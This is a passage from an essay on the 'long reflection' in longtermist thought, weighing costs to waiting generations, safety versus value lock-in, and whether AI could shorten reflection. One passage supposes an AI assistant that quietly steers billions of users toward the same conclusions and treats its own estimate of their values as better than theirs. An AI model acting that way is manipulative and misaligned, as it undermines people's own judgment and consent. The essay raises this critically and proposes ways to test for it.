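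Reflection could still be useful without agreement. *For A Deep Reflection* draws a comparison with beauty, arguing that someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still make a more beautiful world by planning carefully. People might still agree on which futures are terrible, or divide up distant resources so that different groups could pursue different ideals. But without agreement the reflection has no natural end, so people would need to decide beforehand how to settle any remaining disagreements.

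### Who bears the cost?

A 10,000-year wait would last about 500 generations, and Stocker asks why those generations should give up what they want for people so far in the future. He quotes the Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who asked in the 19th century whether people alive today should be mere pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on. Longer lives might help, because the people who waited would also see the result. But Stocker thinks greatly extending human life is one of the decisions the reflection would have to consider first.

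How much people lose from a delay depends on what has to wait. People in a safe, rich society who could not visit other stars would lose very little that anyone has today, but people who died of diseases their society could have cured would lose far more. This is a good reason to postpone only decisions that would bind later generations, and to allow treatments that people can choose for themselves, even if longer lives eventually change society.

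Schliesser objects that nobody has authorised MacAskill or his movement to make laws for humanity. He thinks MacAskill pays too little attention to people who deeply disagree with him, including those who do not want to be open-minded or take moral risks. A society that required everyone to explore new values would already have chosen a value that many people reject. But letting the first group with the right technology settle the galaxy would also decide for everyone without their consent, while a long reflection would at least give its opponents time to argue.

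### What if safety comes with lock-in?

Stocker thinks it is impossible to make the world safe first and leave the big decisions until later. Ending the risk of nuclear war, for instance, might require a world government or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either would be a momentous political choice. MacAskill imagined that people might enhance their intelligence before reflecting, although whether to do so is one of the questions they would need to reflect on. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* suggests that making the world safe and keeping options open conflict so often that it may not make sense to treat them as separate stages.

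The conflict is real, but its size depends on how people achieve safety. Clean air in buildings protects against a pandemic without settling who governs or what people value. An agreement between two governments to inspect data centres gives them more power, but they can end the agreement. An AI police force that nobody can switch off could lock in its makers' values for as long as it lasted.

Safeguards that last are hard to correct, but a constitution can ease this problem by making some rules harder to change than others. For example, it could make a ban on building mirror bacteria nearly permanent, but require the body that enforces the ban to win renewed support every ten years.

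### A looser version

MacAskill's later idea of viatopia, which Forethought published in January 2026, doesn't require people to achieve safety first and reflect afterwards. He expects that during the transition to superintelligence, people will make decisions that could set humanity's course indefinitely, so they need good ways of reflecting and deciding before the danger has passed.

In a passage that Aldred quotes, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further and suggests that reflection might continue into the deep future, with people taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise. Humanity might then begin spreading to the stars before it had finished reflecting.

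This looser version largely answers Hanson's objection, because it doesn't require the world to stop changing. But it gives less guidance about which decisions to postpone. A rule that nobody may leave the solar system for 500 years is easy to understand, while a general preference for keeping options open leaves people to argue over each case.

### Could AI make the reflection short?

According to *For A Deep Reflection*, AI might eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could make in 1,000 years alone. The essay calls this a "deep" reflection instead of a long one. Aldred reports that people in private discussions took seriously the possibility of finishing the reflection in weeks, with many very fast AI systems doing most of the thinking.

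Computing power need not be an obstacle. Stocker cites estimates that all human thought so far amounts to about 10^36 computer operations and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 a second, enough to repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. But he notes that building such a machine could itself commit humanity to a dangerous course, and he doubts that philosophy is mostly computation.

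People may also need more time to accept a good argument than to find it. The Quaker Benjamin Lay, whose campaign is important in MacAskill's account of moral progress, published his book against slavery in 1737. Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776, and Britain did not pass a law abolishing slavery in most of its empire until 1833. AI might have answered objections faster, but a shortage of arguments was not the main obstacle during those 96 years, and slave owners would still have had money and power to lose.

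An AI that could persuade people quickly would bring a different danger. Gloor warns that even an assistant designed to be neutral has to choose which arguments to present and how to word them. It might also wrongly treat its own estimate of people's values as more accurate than theirs. If billions of people consulted the same assistant and then agreed, their agreement might show only that it had influenced them all in the same direction.

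People could test for this by giving randomly chosen groups assistants built by different organisations, then comparing the groups' conclusions. If the conclusions depended on the assistant, it would be too early to act on them. Similar conclusions would be more reassuring, though the assistants might share a bias from similar training. MacAskill argued in 2018 that AI should supply the arguments and people should make the final decision, and that telling AI to work out what is right and then do it would be reckless.

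### Two end points

Humanity could reach low risk long before it settles its direction. In the first row of the earlier worked timeline, lasting safeguards arrive in 2046, about 100 years after the first atomic test. If reflection then took ten years with AI's help, humanity would settle its direction in 2056. If it took 10,000 years, that would happen in 12046, and the whole process would take about 100 times as long as reaching safety.

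Humanity's direction could also be settled before the danger is contained. A government that used superintelligence to impose its values permanently in 2036 would do this if people were still exposed to engineered pandemics. If Cotton-Barratt is right that reflection may never finish, there might be no second end point.

Ord defines existential security in terms of risk, so the transition can end before anyone knows what the best future is. But that risk includes the chance of choosing badly, because, as Ord told the Future of Life Institute, a catastrophic choice about what humanity should become would be another existential risk. Suppose all other dangers added up to 1% over the whole future, but there was a 20% chance that humanity would eventually make an irreversible choice that destroyed its potential. The total risk would be about 21%, far too high for existential security. Humanity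 would need a reliable way of making irreversible decisions before the transition could end, but it could make the decisions later.
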